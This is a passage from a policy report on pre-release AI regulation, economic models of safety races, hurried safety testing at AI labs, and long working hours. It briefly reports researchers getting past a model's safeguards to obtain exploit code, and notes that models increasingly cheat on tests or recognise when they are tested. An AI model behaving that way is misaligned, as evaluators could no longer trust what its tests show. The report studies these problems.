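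The fines are also much smaller than Europe's. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum is $600 million, or eleven days of revenue. If money were the only consideration, a large company would pay the California fine to launch even a day earlier, but it may well comply to avoid a public lawsuit by the attorney general. Bores and colleagues, who had sponsored these three state laws, called them the strongest on frontier AI safety "so far" in their September statement asking companies to agree on a pace.

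None of the three laws would apply to the start-up, but another Californian law, SB 243, does. Since January 2026, it has barred companies from letting users talk to a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and they must publish the details. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The protocol requirement is a pre-release duty that applies even to a small product. But legislators did most of the deliberating when they chose which dangers to address, and the start-up could meet every requirement without considering how the chatbot affects a girl's friendships.

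### Washington's voluntary framework

*Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how President Trump began his second term by revoking an order from President Biden that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Sixteen months later, after Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking abilities, Trump brought government testing back in another form.

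The US president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic intelligence, would decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30-day limit covers only the period before this limited release, so the public might wait longer.

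Trump also specified that nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, identified three ways in which a voluntary scheme might miss a danger: a major developer could decline to join, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short. Within days of the order, there were signs that declining might be difficult.

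### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

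The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and found that all of them could write the same code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

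Anthropic responded by training a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, repeats Politico's report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted a request to take Fable down voluntarily.

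Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It said it accepted the limited release because that looked like the quickest route to a full one. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July.

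### Is it a licence?

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In an October article for the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) complained that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it barred companies from sharing models with other governments. In his August article for the Center for American Progress, Conner had argued that the White House was already controlling releases. He wrote that no single step amounted to licensing but that the steps together did, and that no company could treat a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic.

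Conner's view has support on the right as well as the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

Trump's disclaimer is a weaker reply than it looks, because it limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. The Commerce Department acted under export law, which the order didn't change. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in his letter ending the restrictions that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic had therefore needed an actual licence for 18 days, though only for exports.

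A better reply is that two interventions in a month are too few to count as a system. The government initially let Anthropic launch, and OpenAI agreed to limit its release. But Conner seems right that the government can now stop a frontier release when it wants to, and that companies plan around this. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and staff to help them.

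The arrangement lacks most of the protections that make a licence tolerable to the applicant, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Conner gives the example of a White House that, shortly before an election, counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. Under a secret framework, the public would not know. Anthropic asked for the rules to be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers.

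### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

The Trump administration has also tried to remove the states' rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws and attached conditions to some federal funding, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). He told his advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would override state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one (called pre-emption) and a court can strike one down.

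In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The bill would most obviously affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

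Congress had not pre-empted the state laws by the end of November, and the issue was still in dispute. The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Congress did suspend the state laws, companies that sell in Europe would still have to write Model Reports, but these go to the AI Office, so the American public would see less than it does now.

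### China's filing system

China has had a pre-release requirement since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. Any service open to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

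A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions and no more than 5% of a third set, which covers things people may legitimately ask. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The company also samples its training data and discards any source with too much illegal or harmful content. A national standard based on this one took effect in November 2025.

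Officially this is a filing rather than a licence, but the regulator tests models too. A company that launches without completing the filing risks being ordered to suspend the service. An app built on a model that has already been through filing usually needs only a simpler local registration, so a Chinese version of the start-up might launch fairly easily. The measures don't apply to research or to use inside a company.

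Hundreds of fast-changing AI services have gone through pre-release checks in China, so checks on that scale are possible. This isn't evidence that the checks make the services safer for users, since much of what the regulator wants to prevent is political speech.

### Which laws require deliberation?

The table sorts these regimes by the five duties a legislature can impose before release.

| Regime | Report | Assessment | Outside review | Wait | Approval |
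|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, largest models** | To the AI Office | Yes | Usually, under the code | No | No |
| **EU, high-risk uses (from December 2027)** | Entry in a database for most | Yes, signed | For some | No | Only where an outside body certifies |
| **EU data protection law** | No | Yes, if risk is high | If high risk remains | Up to 14 weeks, if high risk remains | No, but the regulator can forbid |
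| **California and New York** | Public | Yes, under the company's own framework | No | No | No |
| **Illinois** | Public | Yes, under the company's own framework | Yearly audit from 2028 | No | No |
| **US federal practice** | No | No | Government tests | Up to 30 days, officially voluntary | Sometimes, in effect |
| **China** | To the regulator | Yes | By the regulator | Until filing is complete | Yes, in effect |

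China and the US federal government have the most power to stop a release, but they mainly check how a model performs on tests, which requires little deliberation from the company. A Chinese company can pass with 90% acceptable answers without discussing whether it should offer the product. American officials look for hacking ability, and a company could give them a model for 30 days without its own staff discussing whether to release it.

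For frontier models, the EU's code comes closest to requiring deliberation. The company has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, hold the model back if it isn't, and explain how it decided. The state laws have a weaker requirement. A large company must describe in its framework how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and then follow that process. In both cases the company makes the judgment itself, and the risks it has to consider are mostly catastrophic ones.

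For ordinary products, data protection law requires more of a company than any AI law now in force. A company must consider the particular people whose data it uses, whether it is a firm of six or OpenAI. The start-up would have to consider what might happen to teenagers who tell a chatbot their secrets. It is less clear whether it must also consider that they might stop seeing their friends, because the duty concerns the risks of handling personal data, and a lawyer could argue that loneliness isn't one of them.

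## Whether competition makes AI companies take less care

Most of these laws leave the company to judge how much care is enough, so it matters whether competition distorts that judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That gives companies a reason to hurry, but they may have stronger reasons not to. Economists have worked out in some detail when competitors would cut corners. There is much less evidence on whether AI companies do so.

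### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

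In this model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, µ, sets how much the teams can differ in skill. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small the teams are so close that cutting corners can decide it.

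Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and µ and e are both 1. Both have chosen a safety level of 0.5, and one considers dropping to 0.49. That would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 on average, because half of all wins end in disaster, so the gain is 0.005. But the risk of disaster would also rise by one percentage point in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

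With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the same cut costs 0.002. The teams keep cutting until a win is worth only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. For n teams, the level at which they stop cutting is

s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
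|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

As expected, teams that mind losing less take more care. More surprisingly, every race in the table is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. AI companies publish their test scores and study each other's products, so they are much closer to the right-hand column than the left.

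This is a good model of a race to a single, decisive invention. It fits an ordinary product launch less well, because the company that comes second still has customers and can try again in three months.

### When a rule would help

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues asked when forcing competitors to be careful would leave them better off. In their model, a careless team works faster but risks a setback that wipes out its winnings, and teams tend to copy whichever strategy has done best.

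A simplified version shows why the size of the risk matters. Two teams compete for a series of prizes, and carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast. In the time two careful teams take to earn 50 each, two careless teams would earn 75 each. If only one team were careless, it would earn 150 and the other would earn nothing. A careless team's expected earnings fall below these figures as the chance of a setback rises.

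| Chance of a setback | Both careful, each earns | Both careless, each earns | One careless team against a careful one earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| **60%** | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| **90%** | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

With a 60% risk, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each gains by being careless if the other is careful, so a rule requiring care helps. With a 90% risk, neither team wants to be careless against a careful rival, so the rule changes little. With a 20% risk, the teams do better when both are careless, so the rule leaves them worse off.

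Han and colleagues find that a rule helps when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is now the speed of a careless team relative to a careful one. If the careless team is 1.5 times as fast, that range is 33% to 78%. Adding teams that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move doesn't change the range. The formulas apply when a large prize is close. When it is far off, careful teams tend to prevail without a rule, and encouraging more risk would sometimes raise average earnings.

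Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this as a reason to find out how large the risk is before writing a rule. But the earnings are those of the racing teams, so a rule that makes both companies poorer may still be good if a chatbot harms its users.

### Release now or test first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) contains the most useful recent model of product launches. In it, two companies can each release a product now, or test it first and release later. Releasing the product reveals for certain whether it is safe, while testing may miss a danger. The company that releases first keeps more than half of the market.

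Suppose two very similar products are either both safe or both dangerous, with a 20% chance of danger, and testing always finds the danger. A company alone in the market earns 100 per period from a safe product. If the product is dangerous, the company pays 450 in liability and then withdraws it. Companies that share the market split these amounts.

If both companies test first, each expects to earn 40. If one releases immediately and keeps 70% of the later market, it loses 10 on average in the first period (80 in profit less 90 in liability) and earns 56 in the second, for a total of 46. The company that waited gets 24. If both release immediately, each gets 35. Each company therefore does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both get 35 instead of the 40 they would get if both tested first.

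A company with no rival would test first if liability were above 400, but liability would have to exceed 560 to ensure that two competitors did the same. An amount that makes one company careful may therefore be too small once it has a rival. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation may be justified where governments can't reduce the advantage of being first.

Whether companies rush also depends on what each expects the other to do. When the first to release would keep only 60% of the market, each company would wait if it expected its rival to wait, but release if it expected its rival to release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

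When tests are poor, competition can instead lead each company to hold back and wait for its rival's customers to discover any danger, even though the two companies together would earn more by releasing. For example, a company unsure how a companion chatbot affects teenagers might sensibly let a rival launch one first.

Whether competition makes AI companies take less care depends largely on how valuable it is to be first. Choi and colleagues cite two advantages: a company learns from its users' conversations, and users find it troublesome to leave an assistant that already knows their habits. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant. If that is right, companies have much less reason to rush than it seems. But a company whose executives wrongly believe it must be first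 will rush anyway.

### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with that exchange and ask why such a pause is so hard to arrange. In their model, two companies keep advancing a technology that might cause a disaster and end both companies' profits. The risk comes from further development, so it disappears once both stop.

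If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both develop the technology only up to a certain limit, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If they find out slowly, a company that stops falls behind while the danger continues, so racing until disaster strikes can be each company's best response to the other. Companies that have little trust in each other's good sense race to disaster in every case.

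Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but their model concerns a different kind of knowledge. In theirs, a company hurries because it knows how close its rival is, whereas here it can stop because it knows that its rival has stopped. An agreement to slow down therefore needs inspectors who can report a halted training run quickly, and it might be safer if they revealed little about how good the AI being trained is. When trust is middling, even prompt reporting tempts each company to wait until it has seen the other stop.

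Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn argue in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that as more companies join the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed rather than safety. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate".

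They also found that if one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Anthropic feared the reverse when it dropped its pledge to halt, arguing that the least careful developers would set the pace. The model gives some reason to think Anthropic underestimated the value of a promise that its rivals believe. But a company can't easily make such a promise if it reserves the right to change its mind.

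### Why most industries avoid this

Car makers and airlines also compete, and they mostly sell safe products. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield tried to explain what might make AI different in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell lists markets, liability law and regulation as the usual incentives to make safe products. If these are too weak, for example because buyers can't judge how safe a product is, competition can push a company's spending on safety below what would be best for society.

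The paper identifies five things that make companies more likely to take care: trusting rivals to do the same, a large shared gain if everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain from being the only careless one, and a large shared loss if everyone is careless. As OpenAI wrote in its summary of the paper, cooperating in this sense means taking precautions, and developers can still compete. In the example of releasing now or testing first, a company that tests while its rival releases gets 24 instead of the 35 it would get by releasing too, a loss of 11. A company that releases while its rival tests gets 46 instead of the 40 it would get by testing too, a gain of 6. If both the loss and the gain fell below zero, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the rush would end without any agreement.

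### Protein structures

None of these models is evidence that real people take less care when they race. The best measurement of whether they do comes from biology, where researchers compete to be the first to publish the shape that each protein molecule folds into. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data.

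In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to compare about 20,000 structures. They identified a race wherever separate teams were working on the same protein at the same time. They also estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone solved it, by predicting its citations from facts such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it.

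Races were over 60% more likely for proteins near the top of that ranking than for those near the bottom. Projects took about 21 months on average, and teams finished those on important proteins more than two months sooner. The quality of their results was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical structure of an unimportant protein is better than about three-quarters of the structures of important ones.

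To check whether important proteins are just harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for size and complexity, which hardly changed the results. When they compared projects from the same laboratory, about three-quarters of the quality gap remained, but the difference in speed became small enough to be due to chance. Quality fell less as importance rose in government-funded groups whose job was to map many proteins and who cared less about publishing first, as one would expect if racing lowered quality.

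They then ran an experiment, asking scientists from several fields about a project and randomly varying how much competition it seemed to face. Those who thought the competition was fierce planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Scientists may not do what they say they plan to do, but their answers and the archive together are strong evidence that competition itself makes people take less care.

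In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race received only 21% fewer citations than the winners. People therefore rush even when coming second still has value. A company launching a chatbot is closer to this situation than to the winner-takes-all race that Armstrong and colleagues imagined.

Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by running new experiments at about $120,000 each, which cost more than having the first team slow down. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

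Unlike a biologist who publishes a low-quality structure, an AI company that releases a flawed product might face a lawsuit. But biologists rushed even though anyone can look up a structure's score in the archive. There is no public score for how a chatbot affects its users over six months, so its maker has even less to lose by not checking.

### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case of hurried testing of an AI model came before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Three anonymous sources told the *Washington Post*, in a story reprinted by the *Sun Journal*, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said. The tests took one week, or nine days according to sources cited by *Fortune*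 (2024).

OpenAI confirmed part of this. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". The team had prepared by rehearsing the tests and booking human evaluators in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results. If something alarming turned up, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners", and promised more time in future.

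The fallback plan is a point in OpenAI's favour, because it let the company keep its release date without releasing a model that failed the tests. But the plan covered only dangers that a week of tests could reveal. That week of testing is also unrelated to the flattering version of GPT-4o, which came from an update a year later.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, which spoke to eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The newspaper also reported that some tests used earlier versions of a model than the one released to the public, and OpenAI replied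 that the versions were practically identical.

The evaluator METR said much the same under its own name. In its published evaluation of o3, the model OpenAI released that month, METR noted that it had done the work in a relatively short time.

In July 2026, testers complained to Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks for their work. By then they often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much each could use it, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had. Testing had also become harder and needed more time, because models increasingly cheat or recognise that someone is testing them, and a realistic test of hacking ability may need secret software flaws that cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

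### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later and added detail afterwards. Google had promised governments that it would report on the safety of its major models, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it in August of breaking that promise. Google said that it had tested the model before release, that the March version was experimental, and that it was meeting its commitments.

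OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model wasn't at the frontier. This was a defensible reading of its own practice, but it shows how easily a company can avoid a voluntary duty through how it classifies a model.

Google may have finished its tests on time and published the report late only because launching had a higher priority than writing up the results. Even that would be a small example of competition making a company take less care. For those three weeks, millions of people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but outsiders couldn't check what Google had found. California has since required large developers to publish the report by the day of release, which closes most of this gap.

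### Other reasons for shorter tests

Automation may explain why some tests are shorter. But it doesn't help an outside evaluator who keeps reaching a usage cap, and it might not have found what GPT-4's testers took two months to notice.

Another possibility is that each release now changes less. If a company releases a slightly better model every two months, a six-month study of each would make little sense, and most of what testers learned about the last one still applies. OpenAI's staff expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, which suggests they saw it as a small step in dangerous capabilities. But companies also advertise many of these releases as large advances, and they can't consistently call the same releases small to justify less testing.

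Companies may also have moved testing earlier. OpenAI says more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o, and that it used weaknesses they found in earlier versions to design later tests. The final week was therefore only part of the testing. This is the most persuasive of the three explanations for that launch, though it doesn't explain why the staff who ran the tests felt rushed.

Most of the evidence also comes from people who won't give their names, and unhappy employees are more likely to call a reporter than contented ones. But William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said publicly that he had seen "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team there, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Given these accounts and OpenAI's own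 admission, it is fairly safe to say that the company hurried some of its tests.

It is much less certain that rivals were the reason. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which looks like competition, but companies also choose dates for publicity or because customers are waiting. One tester quoted by the *Financial Times* blamed the shorter tests on growing demand, which might make even a company with no rivals hurry.

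Applying Hill and Stein's method to AI releases could settle much of this. It would require the date the company finished each model, the hours it spent on each test, and the date of the nearest rival launch. If testing time fell most when a rival was about to launch, automation couldn't be the whole explanation. Only the companies have these records, but a regulator could ask for them.

### What pushes the other way

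Taking care improves a company's reputation and wins it customers, but mainly when it prevents faults that people can see. Business customers see more faults than most because they can test a product before they buy it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that how AI companies choose to make money may raise or lower their customers' demand for safety. A company that sells to hospitals competes partly on reliability. If it also runs a consumer app that earns more the longer people use it, a rival's more addictive product gives it a reason to take less care. Competition could therefore make the same company more careful with one product and less careful with another.

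OpenAI's decisions to hold back its Astra models in 2026 show that a company in a close race can still delay a release. They are consistent with models of AI races in which a company waits if it expects to lose more from a dangerous release than it would gain by being first. After its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI had good reason to expect the loss to be greater. Both delays concerned what a model might do to computer systems or without permission, which tests can reveal within days, rather than harm that builds up slowly in the people who use the product.

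## Working hours and launch deadlines inside AI companies

A company that wants to release sooner without cutting its tests can make its staff work longer hours. Many AI companies do this, though nobody has measured the hours well. Critics argue that people working such hours can't also think about what a product will do to its users. But when practitioners explain why they skipped an ethical question, they talk less about hours than about launch dates and who has the power to move them.

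### How long people work

In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI companies were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. Several of the researchers compared their circumstances to war, according to *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025).

The BBC heard similar accounts in August 2026 from current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic said big development pushes, known as sprints, could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). One technical employee worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving OpenAI in 2025. That person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at a start-up, and much longer in the sprints before a launch,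 according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*.

A 90-hour week is almost 13 hours of work every day, which leaves someone who sleeps seven hours a night about four hours a day for everything else.

Some start-ups advertise their long hours. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, expects more than 80 a week, as Orosz (2025) reported in *The Pulse #142*, and its chief executive wrote that many of the staff "literally live where we work". Rilla, a New York start-up, tells people not to apply unless they are excited about working roughly 70 hours a week. Its head of growth said that nearly all of its 80 employees work "996", or 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, according to Fortune (2025). Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told the company's AI staff that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity". If he is right, staff who work 90 hours a week get more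 tired without producing much more.

This evidence comes from interviews, job adverts and executives' statements. Founders who want to impress investors have a reason to exaggerate, as do exhausted employees. Comparisons with time diaries also show that people who report very long weeks tend to overestimate their hours. The *Wall Street Journal* described a core group of researchers and executives, who may work much longer hours than the average employee.

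Surveys are more systematic, but the available ones cover the whole technology industry and ask about feelings or workload. Segal and Rachitsky (2026) published the results of their second annual survey in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*. About 6,000 people took part, and the share with at least moderate burnout rose from about 45% to about 55% in a year, according to Huxiu's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of the results. Burnout was worse in larger companies. Respondents' greatest fear was doing more work for the same pay, rather than losing their jobs. In a survey by the conference organiser Web Summit, 59% of people in tech said that AI had increased their workload (Constantin, 2026, *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds*).

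Many of the people who build frontier models probably work 60 hours a week or more, and some probably work 90 before a release. The companies could answer the remaining questions about hours from their building and login records.

### Strain on the people who test

In September 2026 the *Financial Times* described anxiety and burnout among researchers who study the dangers of AI. According to a summary of the story in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had taken leave or sought counselling for their mental health. Four people familiar with the institute cited the intense testing before each new model's release and how quickly the models were spreading and improving.

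The institute sells nothing and has no competitors. If its staff are working under this pressure, it is partly because they have to work to the companies' launch dates. That matters for any law that relies on independent evaluators. But some of the strain probably comes from the subject rather than the schedule, since people who spend all day working out how a model might help to cause a disaster could lose sleep even if their hours were reasonable.

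### "No time to think of ethics"

Griffin, Green and Welie interviewed 40 practitioners from around the world between February and October 2022 for *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2024). They asked whether the practitioners had ever been unsure of the right thing to do with a dataset or model in the previous five years. Of the 37 who answered, 27 said yes.

Fifteen people said they had gone or would go to colleagues for help, 11 named their managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics, although nearly a hundred existed for AI. Only one person would have asked the people the system affected.

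Many practitioners told the interviewers, without being asked, what got in the way of ethical thinking. Pressure to get products to market was one of the three most common obstacles. A data scientist said that "there is no time to think of ethics" beyond asking whether the product obeys the relevant law, and that once the answer is yes, "it's a mad race".

Another obstacle to applying ethics was a narrow focus, partly because the technical work takes up so much attention. One practitioner said it is hard to apply ethics after struggling for six hours to get a piece of software to run. The most common obstacle was incentives that favoured profit and reputation, which a company could have even without being in a hurry.

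Two cases from the interviews show the difference. In one, a data scientist was fairly sure how to deal with an ethical problem, but the company had made commitments to customers and wouldn't allow the time. The task became how to "make this look good on paper and still release it on time". The data scientist complained to coworkers but feared a lawsuit for going to the press, and ridicule or dismissal for going to senior managers. In the other case, lack of time wasn't the problem. A practitioner noticed that a bank's model was lending much less to women than to men and told the boss, who answered, "it is what it is".

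Griffin and colleagues recruited volunteers through LinkedIn, and people who agree to discuss ethics may care about it more than most. Only seven of the 40 worked in the technology industry, while others worked in fields such as health care, finance and universities. The study is good evidence of how these obstacles work, but not of how common they are at OpenAI or Google.

### Who controls the launch date

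Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied large companies more directly in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people whose job was to make AI products more responsible, at firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, often because they had signed confidentiality agreements.

The ethics staff said most of their colleagues were friendly and willing to help. But the staff lacked power, which lay with the product managers, who control a product's budget and schedule. If a fairness problem required new data, for example, somebody had to persuade the product team to pay for it. Senior executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and a former ethics worker recalled product teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Another said sometimes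 no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after training the model, shortly before release. Reviewers then had to propose large changes when little time was left, which made them look obstructive. Teams welcomed the same advice much more when a product was still an idea, because they could follow it without throwing work away. Late reviews would have caused this problem even if staff had worked normal hours.

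The companies' targets made objecting harder. An intern at a firm that measured success by how much people used its platform had to show that making the product more responsible would save more money than it lost. He never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams, so any ally he won might soon move to other work.

Staff who objected risked their careers, since companies mostly promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving metrics. One man, called Dave in the study, had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to be the one who found a serious fault just before or after a launch. He would then have had to tell a team to cancel its product or become a whistleblower, with no protection. People from marginalised groups told the researchers that they often felt a stronger duty to speak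 up and faced more hostility when they did.

Ali and colleagues explain the result as decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between what an organisation says it does and what happens. Sometimes staff don't follow the policy, as when a company promises to review every product but teams launch without a review. In other cases staff follow the policy but it makes little difference, as when every product is reviewed, but only in the final week, when nobody is willing to change anything. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this second kind of decoupling, because its results are hard to measure and the demand for it comes mainly from outside the company.

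Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The executives who publish the principles may believe in them, and the reviewers certainly do, but the reviewers may still be cut off from the people who make decisions. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

A director at one large company took the opposite view, telling them he had never needed to consult the fairness team because his company was well managed, reviewed its launches and rarely had such problems. Academics had publicly criticised that company's algorithms for racial bias several times.

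Companies have added many formal processes since these interviews, but mostly for catastrophic risks. Testers who had doubts about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update could report those doubts but couldn't stop the release.

More recent accounts suggest that speaking up can still be risky. In October 2026, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned that their dismissals could discourage other staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). That effect doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's reasons, because colleagues will act on what they believe happened.

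### What shorter hours would change

People who criticize AI companies usually treat long hours, tight launch dates and a lack of authority to stop a launch as a single problem. A limit on hours would directly address only the first, and could make tight launch dates harder to meet.

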